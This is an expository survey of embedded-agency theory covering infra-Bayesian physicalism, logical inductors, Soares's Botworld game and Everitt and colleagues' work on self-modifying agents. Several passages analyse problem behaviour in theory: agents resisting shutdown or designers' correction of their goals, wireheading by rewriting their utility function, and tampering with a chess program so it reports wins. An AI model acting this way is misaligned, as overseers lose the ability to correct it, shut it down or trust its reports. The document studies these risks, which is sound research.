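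A set can describe part of the world correctly without specifying the rest. For example, a hypothesis can state that each percept copies the last action and leave the actions unrestricted. The agent therefore no longer needs an exact description of a world that contains it. Kosoy argues that it cannot have such a description, because the universe is larger than the agent.

In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a hypothesis is a set $\Theta$ of joint distributions over $\Gamma\times\Phi$. Here $\Phi$ is the set of possible physical states, which may differ between hypotheses, so one can use particles and another fields. $\Gamma$ is the set of all ways to assign an output to every program the agent considers, including its own source code. The agent doesn't know which assignment is correct, since it can't run every program. A hypothesis can express that an arm moves if a certain program outputs 1,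 without mentioning anyone's actions or percepts.

### When does a world run a program?

To find itself in such a world, the agent needs a test for whether the world runs its program. The idea is to ask whether the physical state would look different if the program's output were different. Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if the program outputs 1, and with probability 0.2 if it outputs 0. The total variation distance between these two distributions is

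$$d=\tfrac12\big(|0.9-0.2|+|0.1-0.8|\big)=0.7.$$

Kosoy and Appel prove that if the agent knows nothing about the program's output, the probability that the world does not run the program is at most $1-d$, here 0.3. If the lamp followed the output exactly, $d$ would be 1 and the world would certainly run the program, whereas a lamp that ignored the output would make $d$ equal 0, and the program might not run.

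The general test, which they call the bridge transform, handles any number of programs. It adds a third variable $\alpha$ to each hypothesis, the set of assignments that the physical state can't rule out. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives a program the same output, the world runs that program. A weighting $\theta(y,\alpha,x)$ of assignments, sets and physical states is allowed if $y$ is always in $\alpha$ and if, for every function $s$ that replaces assignments with others,

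$$\theta_s(y',x)=\sum_{\alpha\ni y'}\ \sum_{y\,:\,s(y)=y'}\theta(y,\alpha,x)\quad\text{belongs to }\Theta.$$

In words, we may change what the programs output, as long as physics can't tell the difference, and must still end up with a belief the hypothesis permits. (The weights may add up to less than 1, which takes care of the cases that the replacement removes.)

In the lamp example, the weight on "the program does not run" has a lit part and a dark part. If we set the output to 0, the lit part can be at most 0.2 and the dark part at most 0.8. If we set it to 1, the limits are 0.9 and 0.1. Both pairs of limits must hold, so the total is at most $0.2+0.1=0.3$, as before.

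A crushed chip may still send a "press" signal once in 1,000 days, but it does so regardless of what the robot's program would have output. The test correctly gives a distance of 0, so the accidental press is no sign that the program is still running. Joint AIXI and the deep planner both mistook such a press for survival.

The agent also needs no bridge for the two machines in the grid. Tomorrow the world will run the program on both "red" and "green", so the agent needs a good policy for both inputs and doesn't have to guess which machine it is. Under the hypothesis, the same output controls both arms at the door, so the agent compares 4 with 0 and pushes. Yudkowsky found this kind of reasoning about copies missing in AIXI.

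The theory also changes which hypotheses about the anvil are simple. Under a physicalist hypothesis, the law that describes how other machines' chips are crushed also covers the robot's chip, with no extra bits. Kosoy and Appel argue that a hypothesis in which physics makes an exception for one agent's inputs must describe that agent, which takes about as many bits as its source code. If the code takes 300 bits, the hypothesis with the exception starts with about $2^{-300}$ of the weight of the one without it. That would settle the dispute between Bensinger and Cyan in Cyan's favour. However, the argument is informal, and Kosoy and Appel leave open what the natural simplicity prior over physicalist hypotheses is.

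### What they prove

Most of the theorems concern the bridge transform and assume finite sets and a fixed lifetime. The transform always exists and leaves the original beliefs about physics and programs unchanged. A more informative hypothesis never gives less information about which programs run. If the world is Cartesian, the transform implies that the agent's program runs on exactly the histories that occur, so each policy gets the same loss as in the ordinary theory. This still holds if the agent has a computer to experiment with, provided the programs on it are not entangled with the agent's own.

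To compare policies, the agent imagines that its program follows each one, but only on histories it could really have reached. It takes no responsibility for copies that someone has started with fake memories. Kosoy and Appel call this rule tentative. They have not yet proved that their agents learn quickly, or more quickly than Cartesian ones, though faster learning was one of their main reasons for giving up bridges.

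Their answer to Soares's diamond problem is that goals can refer to the world by attaching value to the programs it runs. To value diamonds, one writes a program that simulates a theory of physics with atoms in it, and the test then determines whether the actual world, whatever it consists of, runs that simulation. They don't yet know how to do this for a theory of physics that involves chance.

The theory does not cover AIXI itself, because it locates an agent by its source code and AIXI has none. Kosoy and Appel see no obvious way to define a "physicalist AIXI", though they expect that agents of arbitrarily high finite intelligence exist. They also reject the suggestion that, because AIXI's prior covers every computable alternative, it could learn to think like a physicalist. A physicalist prior refers to the agent's own code. They argue that an agent that is highly intelligent by their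 measure must have long code, so its Cartesian prior gives physicalism very little weight.

### The price of never ruling a program out

The test can show that a world runs a program, but it can never show that the world doesn't, because a closer look at the physics might reveal finer structure that depends on the program.

Together with worst-case reasoning, this restricts what an agent can want. Suppose it wants to prevent a certain program from running, and assigns a loss of 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't. Since it can never rule out that the program runs somewhere below the level of known physics, it counts a loss of 1 whatever it does, so this preference doesn't affect its choices. Only preferences for more programs to run can affect them. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. If an agent cares only about two experiences, a red room and a green room, it must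 rank having neither as the worst outcome and having both as the best.

For an agent that cares only about its own experience, they propose the loss

$$L_{\text{phys}}=\min_{h}\ \max_{d\,\supseteq\,h}\ L(d),$$

where $h$ runs over the histories its copies actually experience and $d$ over the complete lives that could continue $h$. If a copy dies early, the formula assumes the worst possible continuation. Death is therefore never better than any life. Martin and colleagues found that a reward maximiser takes a certainly fatal action if all its rewards are negative. A selfish physicalist agent would have no reason to, however miserable its life (which also makes it reluctant to let anyone shut it down).

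When there are several copies, the minimum depends only on the best-off one. If the first machine in the grid is heading for a loss of 0.8 and the second for 0.3, the agent's loss is 0.3. It stays 0.3 if an anvil crushes the first machine, so the agent has no reason to protect that machine. Kosoy and Appel call this particular formula somewhat arbitrary, but under any selfish loss that obeys the monotonicity principle, creating another copy can never increase the loss.

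Most people can imagine lives worse than death and worlds worse than nothing, and Kosoy considers this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. The original post suggests several ways out. Humans may not be perfect physicalists, or their apparent wish for death may reflect some doubt that death is final. The formalism may be wrong, or we may have to accept its odd consequences. One simple repair is to keep only the hypotheses in which as few programs as possible run, but then the theorems about more detailed descriptions of the world no longer hold. A later note in the post says there do seem to be interesting ways to avoid the principle.

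It is also unclear whether "this world runs that program" is an objective fact. If an agent is certain of a program's output, the test counts the program as running, whatever the world is like. Kosoy's example is $2+2$, which the universe always counts as running. With ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, more or less every program passes the test, so the theory needs sets of distributions instead. The agent must also stay uncertain about its own future choices. The agents in the previous section, by contrast, can become nearly certain of what they will do, which leaves them little basis for judging the alternatives. Kosoy and Appel suggest that rational physicalists who know about each other might come to agree on which programs run, but they have not proved it.

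## What can be said of an agent that is smaller than its world and can change itself?

An accurate self-model is of limited use to an agent that can't work out in time what the model implies. Suppose a robot has a complete and correct description of its own chip. It could simulate the chip to find out what the chip will do in the next second, but the simulation has to run on the same chip and takes longer than a second, so the robot acts before it has the answer.

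Most theories of embedded agency avoid this difficulty. A reflective oracle supplies the output probabilities of every machine, so the agent doesn't have to compute them. Infra-Bayesianism lets an agent leave a program's output open, but the agent still needs to know what to expect when it has done only part of a calculation. Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agent is also harder to analyze because it is both small and able to change itself. If it considers upgrading itself, it has to predict a program more powerful than itself.

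### Prices for mathematical claims

Ordinary probability theory leaves no room for doubt about the result of a calculation. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the axioms of arithmetic, just as 1+1=2 does. A consequence can't be less probable than what it follows from, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, call doubt about such facts logical uncertainty. Thinking alone can remove it, unlike doubt about a coin toss.

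Their theory treats probabilities as prices in a stock market. A share in a sentence $\phi$ pays \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probability for $\phi$ on day $n$, written $\mathbb P_n(\phi)$, is the price at which it must buy or sell shares that day. Meanwhile, a slow process publishes theorems. By day $n$, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most $n$ characters.

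Traders try to profit from bad prices. A trader's orders may depend on all prices so far, including today's, but it has to compute its strategy for day $n$ in a time that grows only polynomially with $n$. Its orders must also change continuously with the prices. Let $T_i$ be its trades on day $i$, and let $W$ be any way of labelling sentences true or false that fits the theorems published by day $n$. The trader exploits the market if the set of possible values of its holdings,

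$$\Big\{\,W\Big(\sum_{i\le n}T_i\Big)\;:\;n\ge 1,\ W\text{ consistent with the theorems of day }n\Big\},$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, it makes unlimited gains at limited risk.

Suppose the price of "1+1=2" stays at \$0.50 forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has never risked more than \$50. By day 1,000 it has paid \$500 for shares worth \$1,000. The trader exploits the market because its profit keeps growing while its risk stays limited.

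A logical inductor is a reasoner whose prices no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every process that publishes theorems. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a short companion paper, adds that the polynomial time limit isn't crucial to the definition. A stricter limit would give a faster but less capable inductor.

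The construction simulates the traders and combines them into one large trader, which takes more of them into account each day and keeps them within budgets. It then searches for prices at which this large trader has nothing to gain. Such prices exist because the trader's orders change continuously with prices, so between a price at which it buys and a price at which it sells, there is one at which it does neither. The existence proof for reflective oracles relied on a similar fixed point.

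### A price that settles before the proof

Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every number it receives, but nobody can prove this in general. The only way to confirm it for a particular $n$ is then to run the program, and the result arrives on day $2^n$. For 30, that is about a billion days, or nearly three million years.

Let $\phi_n$ be the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for $\phi_n$ on day $n$ tends to \$1. The inductor learns the pattern from the early cases and applies it to later ones long before anyone can check them.

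Their argument goes roughly like this. Suppose the price of $\phi_n$ on day $n$ were below \$0.95 for infinitely many $n$. A trader could wait for one of these days, buy a share, hold it until the program finishes, collect \$1 and start again. It would make at least 5 cents each time and never have more than \$1 at risk, so its profits would grow without limit. No efficient trader can do this to a logical inductor, so the price must eventually stay above \$0.95. The same argument works for \$0.99 or any other price below \$1. (The full proof smooths out the trader's decisions to make them continuous.)

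The argument also shows why the theorem is of little practical help. If this trader buys a share on day 10, it gets its money on day 1,024. If it buys the next one on day 1,025, it waits until day $2^{1025}$, a number with 309 digits. Cleverer traders would correct the price sooner, but the criterion sets no limit on how long this takes.

When there is no pattern to learn, the inductor settles on a frequency. If no efficient method can pick out far-off digits of π that are more likely than the rest to be 7, the probability it assigns to "this digit is a 7" tends to 10%. A defender of AIXItl could treat long calculations as noise, and this theorem gives a condition under which a reasoner will learn to do that for mathematical claims.

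### What an inductor believes about itself

A logical inductor is itself a program, so the sentences it prices include claims about its own prices. It learns to price these claims accurately, with an error that tends to zero. It can also handle self-referential sentences. Let $\chi_n$ be a sentence that is true exactly if its own price on day $n$ is below \$0.80. If the price were clearly below \$0.80, the sentence would be true and traders would buy; if it were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would sell. The price therefore tends to \$0.80, and it gets so close that no efficient trader can tell which side it is on.

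A reflective oracle handles its version of this paradox by answering at random. The inductor doesn't need to randomize, because the traders can't reliably predict the last decimal places of its price. The inductor is also an ordinary program, so a computable world can contain it, which isn't true of an exact reflective oracle.

The inductor also trusts its later judgement. If it learned that its price for some claim would be above \$0.95 next year, it would price the claim at about \$0.95 or more today, even if its price had been low until then. An agent that makes plans for its later self to carry out needs this kind of trust.

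However, these theorems are about an algorithm, not the machine that runs it. The inductor's prices for next year are well-defined even if an anvil crushes the chip tonight. A robot could trust these prices completely and still be wrong to assume that it will be there to use them. Its chip's survival is a physical question that the axioms of arithmetic don't settle.

Garrabrant and colleagues do have a result about facts of this sort. Let $\mathbb P_\infty$ be the prices that the inductor approaches in the limit, and let $x$ be a string of bits that the axioms say nothing about, such as a robot's percepts. For some constant $C>0$ and every $x$,

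$$\mathbb P_\infty(x) > C\cdot M(x),$$

where $M$ is Solomonoff's prior. In the limit, the inductor is therefore about as good at learning from experience as Solomonoff's method, and its probabilities for the possible next bits always add up to the whole. It gets there only by thinking forever, though. On any given day its prices are computable, so the diagonal argument still provides a world that prints whichever bit they make less likely.

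### From beliefs to actions

Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm, a logical inductor, doesn't decide what to think about and uses its resources inefficiently. If a robot had about a second to avoid a falling anvil, a logical inductor might spend that second on the digits of π instead of working out whether stepping left would help. Garrabrant and colleagues recommend the algorithm as an ideal to compare practical methods with, as Solomonoff's predictor is for ordinary learning. It also isn't quite an agent of limited size, since it has more computing power each day.

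A logical inductor also has no rule for choosing actions, and adding one brings back the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the robot's program never drops anvils, and the inductor has learned this. Its estimate of what would happen if the robot dropped one is then a ratio of two tiny prices, which can be nonsense. In an example by Garrabrant and colleagues, the inductor hasn't yet learned how "and" works for two particular sentences, and the ratio comes to 1,200%. They cap such ratios at 100%, which makes them valid as probabilities but doesn't make them sensible. One of their goals for a good reasoner is to give reasonable answers about what would follow from something false, and they say it is unclear how well logical inductors do this.

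### A robot that has to rewrite itself

An agent made of ordinary parts can also change how it chooses. Soares designed a game in Botworld that an agent can win only by doing this. Botworld is a simulated grid whose robots run their programs in numbered memory registers.

The game has two squares and lasts five steps. Rob starts in the left square with cargo worth \$1. Omega is in the right square with cargo worth \$100, and has shields that Rob can't break in time. Rob's score is the value of everything that robots in the left square are carrying at the end. Omega will swap cargoes only if it can see that Rob is bound to keep his side of the bargain. It doesn't have the power to simulate Rob's whole program, so it inspects his first eight registers, which must contain a short, plain program that will drop Rob's cargo on the next turn.

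To win, Rob has to:

1. Move to the right square.
2. Overwrite his first eight registers with the program that Omega wants to see.
3. Drop the \$1 cargo while Omega drops the \$100 cargo.
4. Pick up the \$100 cargo.
5. Go home.

A short, fixed program can do all of this, but AIXItl can't, no matter how large it is or how often it replays the game with its memory intact. Soares connects AIXItl's percepts to Rob's input register and its actions to the output register. The other registers hold AIXItl's own program, which it can't change, so it never meets Omega's condition. Exact AIXI would fail for the same reason, even in an uncomputable version of Botworld.

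Soares admits that one can design a world to punish any particular agent. But this game doesn't single out AIXItl, because Omega would trade with any robot that put the right program in those registers. One natural reading of Hutter's result is that AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits. The game is a counterexample to that reading, because among programs that run inside the world, a much smaller one does better.

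AIXItl could easily win from outside the game by writing a program for Rob to run. Soares agrees, and says his point is that the trouble starts when AIXItl is physically inside the game. He also considers connecting AIXItl's output to its own program registers. The result would no longer be AIXItl, so none of the theorems about AIXItl would apply.

A commenter on the game expected such a robot to do very badly. It would be AIXItl for one step and then, not knowing what its registers do, would almost certainly replace itself with something useless. The commenter added that any agent that starts out ignorant of its world has this problem. On this view, the short program wins because its author knew the rules, not because it lacks Cartesian assumptions.

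Another commenter proposed a way for AIXItl to rewrite the registers safely. The robot stores a backup of AIXItl, and AIXItl's action is a complete new program for the robot. The new program runs in a language in which every program halts and none can alter the backup, and it always ends by reloading the backup. AIXItl can then treat rewriting the robot as just another action and learn its results by trial and error. Omega doesn't care what is in the remaining registers, so the backup can stay there while the robot makes the trade.

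This seems to answer Soares's claim that a machine running AIXItl can't rewrite its code. The approach works because the designer has drawn a new boundary around the backup. The commenter concedes that AIXItl has no control over the backup and still wouldn't understand that it might die, and that a stricter Omega could demand the registers where the backup is stored. Someone also had to decide in advance which parts of the robot AIXItl may rewrite, and AIXI's theory includes no guidance on that choice.

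### Which agents keep their goals?

An agent that can rewrite itself might also rewrite its own goals. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving each action two parts, $a_t=(\check a_t,\,u_{t+1})$. The first is what the agent does in the world, and the second is the utility function it will have from the next step on. In another version of the model, the second part is the agent's next policy. They assume the agent can make any such change at any time.

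Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and gets reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that is always 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of an action:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hedonistic:}\quad & \mathbb E\,[\,u_{t+1}+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
\text{ignorant:}\quad & \mathbb E\,[\,u_t+\gamma V^{\pi}\,]\\
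\text{realistic:}\quad & \mathbb E\,[\,u_t+\gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $V$ is the value of everything after this step. The hedonistic agent judges each outcome by the utility function it will have by then, while the ignorant and realistic agents judge the whole future by their current one. The ignorant agent assumes that its current policy $\pi$ will keep choosing its actions, whereas the realistic agent expects the modified policy $\pi_{t+1}$ to take over.

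Suppose each step is one game, the agent wins half of its games, and $\gamma=0.9$. If it no longer cared about chess, it would win one game in ten. It can type the command without spoiling the current game.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 1.4 |

The hedonistic agent types the command, the realistic agent refuses, and the ignorant agent is indifferent. Everitt and colleagues prove all three results in general. They show that a realistic agent whose first policy is optimal will only adopt later policies that also choose the best actions by its original goal. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does not modify itself. The new theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties unhelpfully.

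Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on a dualistic view of the world are typically ignorant in this sense, and AIXI's row of maxima makes the same assumption. The theorem about ignorant agents is therefore one of the few proofs that support the behaviour claim. Its result is weaker than Yudkowsky's prediction, because the agent does not seek to damage itself. But the agent also gives no weight to avoiding damage, so it would tear a cable out of its own processor if the copper brought a tiny reward.

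The proof assumes that the agent's modifications affect its percepts only through its later actions. The recalculating version of AIXI could learn from tampering that a torn cable changes what its arm does. It would then have a reason to leave the cable alone, even though it expects to keep choosing the best actions.

The realistic agent has a large advantage because the model specifies exactly what each modification does. Everitt and colleagues say that a more general theory should have the agent learn this, and they call its good performance "nearly tautological". The theorem also doesn't stop the agent from tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins. Keeping its first goal can also be a drawback, because the agent will resist designers who want to correct a badly specified goal. If its designers meant its goal to improve with experience, the agent may turn itself into one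 that no longer learns. It may also remove any exploration that lowers its expected utility, such as the random actions that Kim and Lee added to Self-AIXI.

### Would AIXI pay for a faster chip?

More computing power is useless to exact AIXI but useful to every approximation of it. Suppose a prize worth 10 is in the left box if the billionth digit of π is even, and in the right box if it is odd. A robot that knows this rule but can't calculate the digit in time picks a box at random and expects 5. With a chip fast enough to find the digit, it would get 10, so the chip is worth up to 5 to it. AIXI's formula gives the chip no value, so a robot that plans as if it were exact AIXI would turn down the chip, even for free, if installing it took any effort.

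An agent with a logical inductor's beliefs could understand what the chip is for. It prices "the digit is even" at about \$0.50 today and expects a price near \$0 or \$1 once it has done the calculation. It would still need a rule for choosing actions to turn that expected change into a reason to buy the chip.

The recalculating version of AIXI might come to value speed in a different way, because an approximation of it would see disagreements with its own past choices as interference. Suppose engineers vary the speed of its chip, and it disagrees with 40% of its past choices at quarter speed, 30% at half speed and 20% at full speed. It could guess that doubling the full speed would reduce this to 10%. If it loses one unit of reward for each faulty choice, it would gain an average of 0.1 units per choice from the faster chip. These figures are invented, and they leave out mistakes that it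 never discovers.

Wyeth leaves the question open, and he accepted a reader's point that an agent may find increases in its intelligence harder to understand than decreases. Engineers can slow a robot's chip down to show it the effects, but the robot can test its prediction about a chip twice as fast only by installing one. Less capable versions are also easier to simulate, and a crushed chip is easier still because it hardly does anything. AIXItl's work doubles with each extra bit of program length, so it could simulate a version of itself with ten fewer bits in about a thousandth of the time it takes to choose an action, while a version with ten more bits would take about a thousand times as long.

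A rough forecast may be enough. A chess player can be confident that a stronger program will win without being able to predict its moves. The reader suggested that an agent could extrapolate from trends in the same way, but doubted that this would work for a series of upgrades in which each designs the next.

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic test for upgrades can always give an answer and accept a new program exactly when it is better than the old one. Their proof is another diagonal argument. In it, a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad if it outputs 0, and the current program is bad. A new program runs the test on itself, then outputs 0 if the test accepts it and 1 if the test rejects it, so the test is wrong in both cases. A randomized test that errs at most a third of the time is also impossible, and so is a search that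 only has to find one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains any.

The theorem concerns the worst case, a program written to defeat the test. The faster chip only runs the old program at twice the speed, so the theorem has less bearing on it than its subject suggests. The theorem also doesn't explain why upgrades are harder to foresee than damage, because the same construction defeats any test meant to accept exactly the changes that make a program worse.

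It matters more for an agent that rewrites its own code over and over. Moser and colleagues show that a test can reliably judge a limited number of proposals by what each does in a limited time. But they also construct a series of upgrades in which the score over that limited time rises every time while the true score falls. For example, a robot that tests each new program for 1,000 steps could accept one that does slightly better for those steps, then makes the robot drop an anvil on its own head at step 1,001.

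The alternative is for the agent to accept only changes it can prove are improvements. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that can rewrite any part of itself, works this way. If its proofs are sound, it never accepts a change for the worse, but it may never switch to a better program because it can't find a proof that the program is better.
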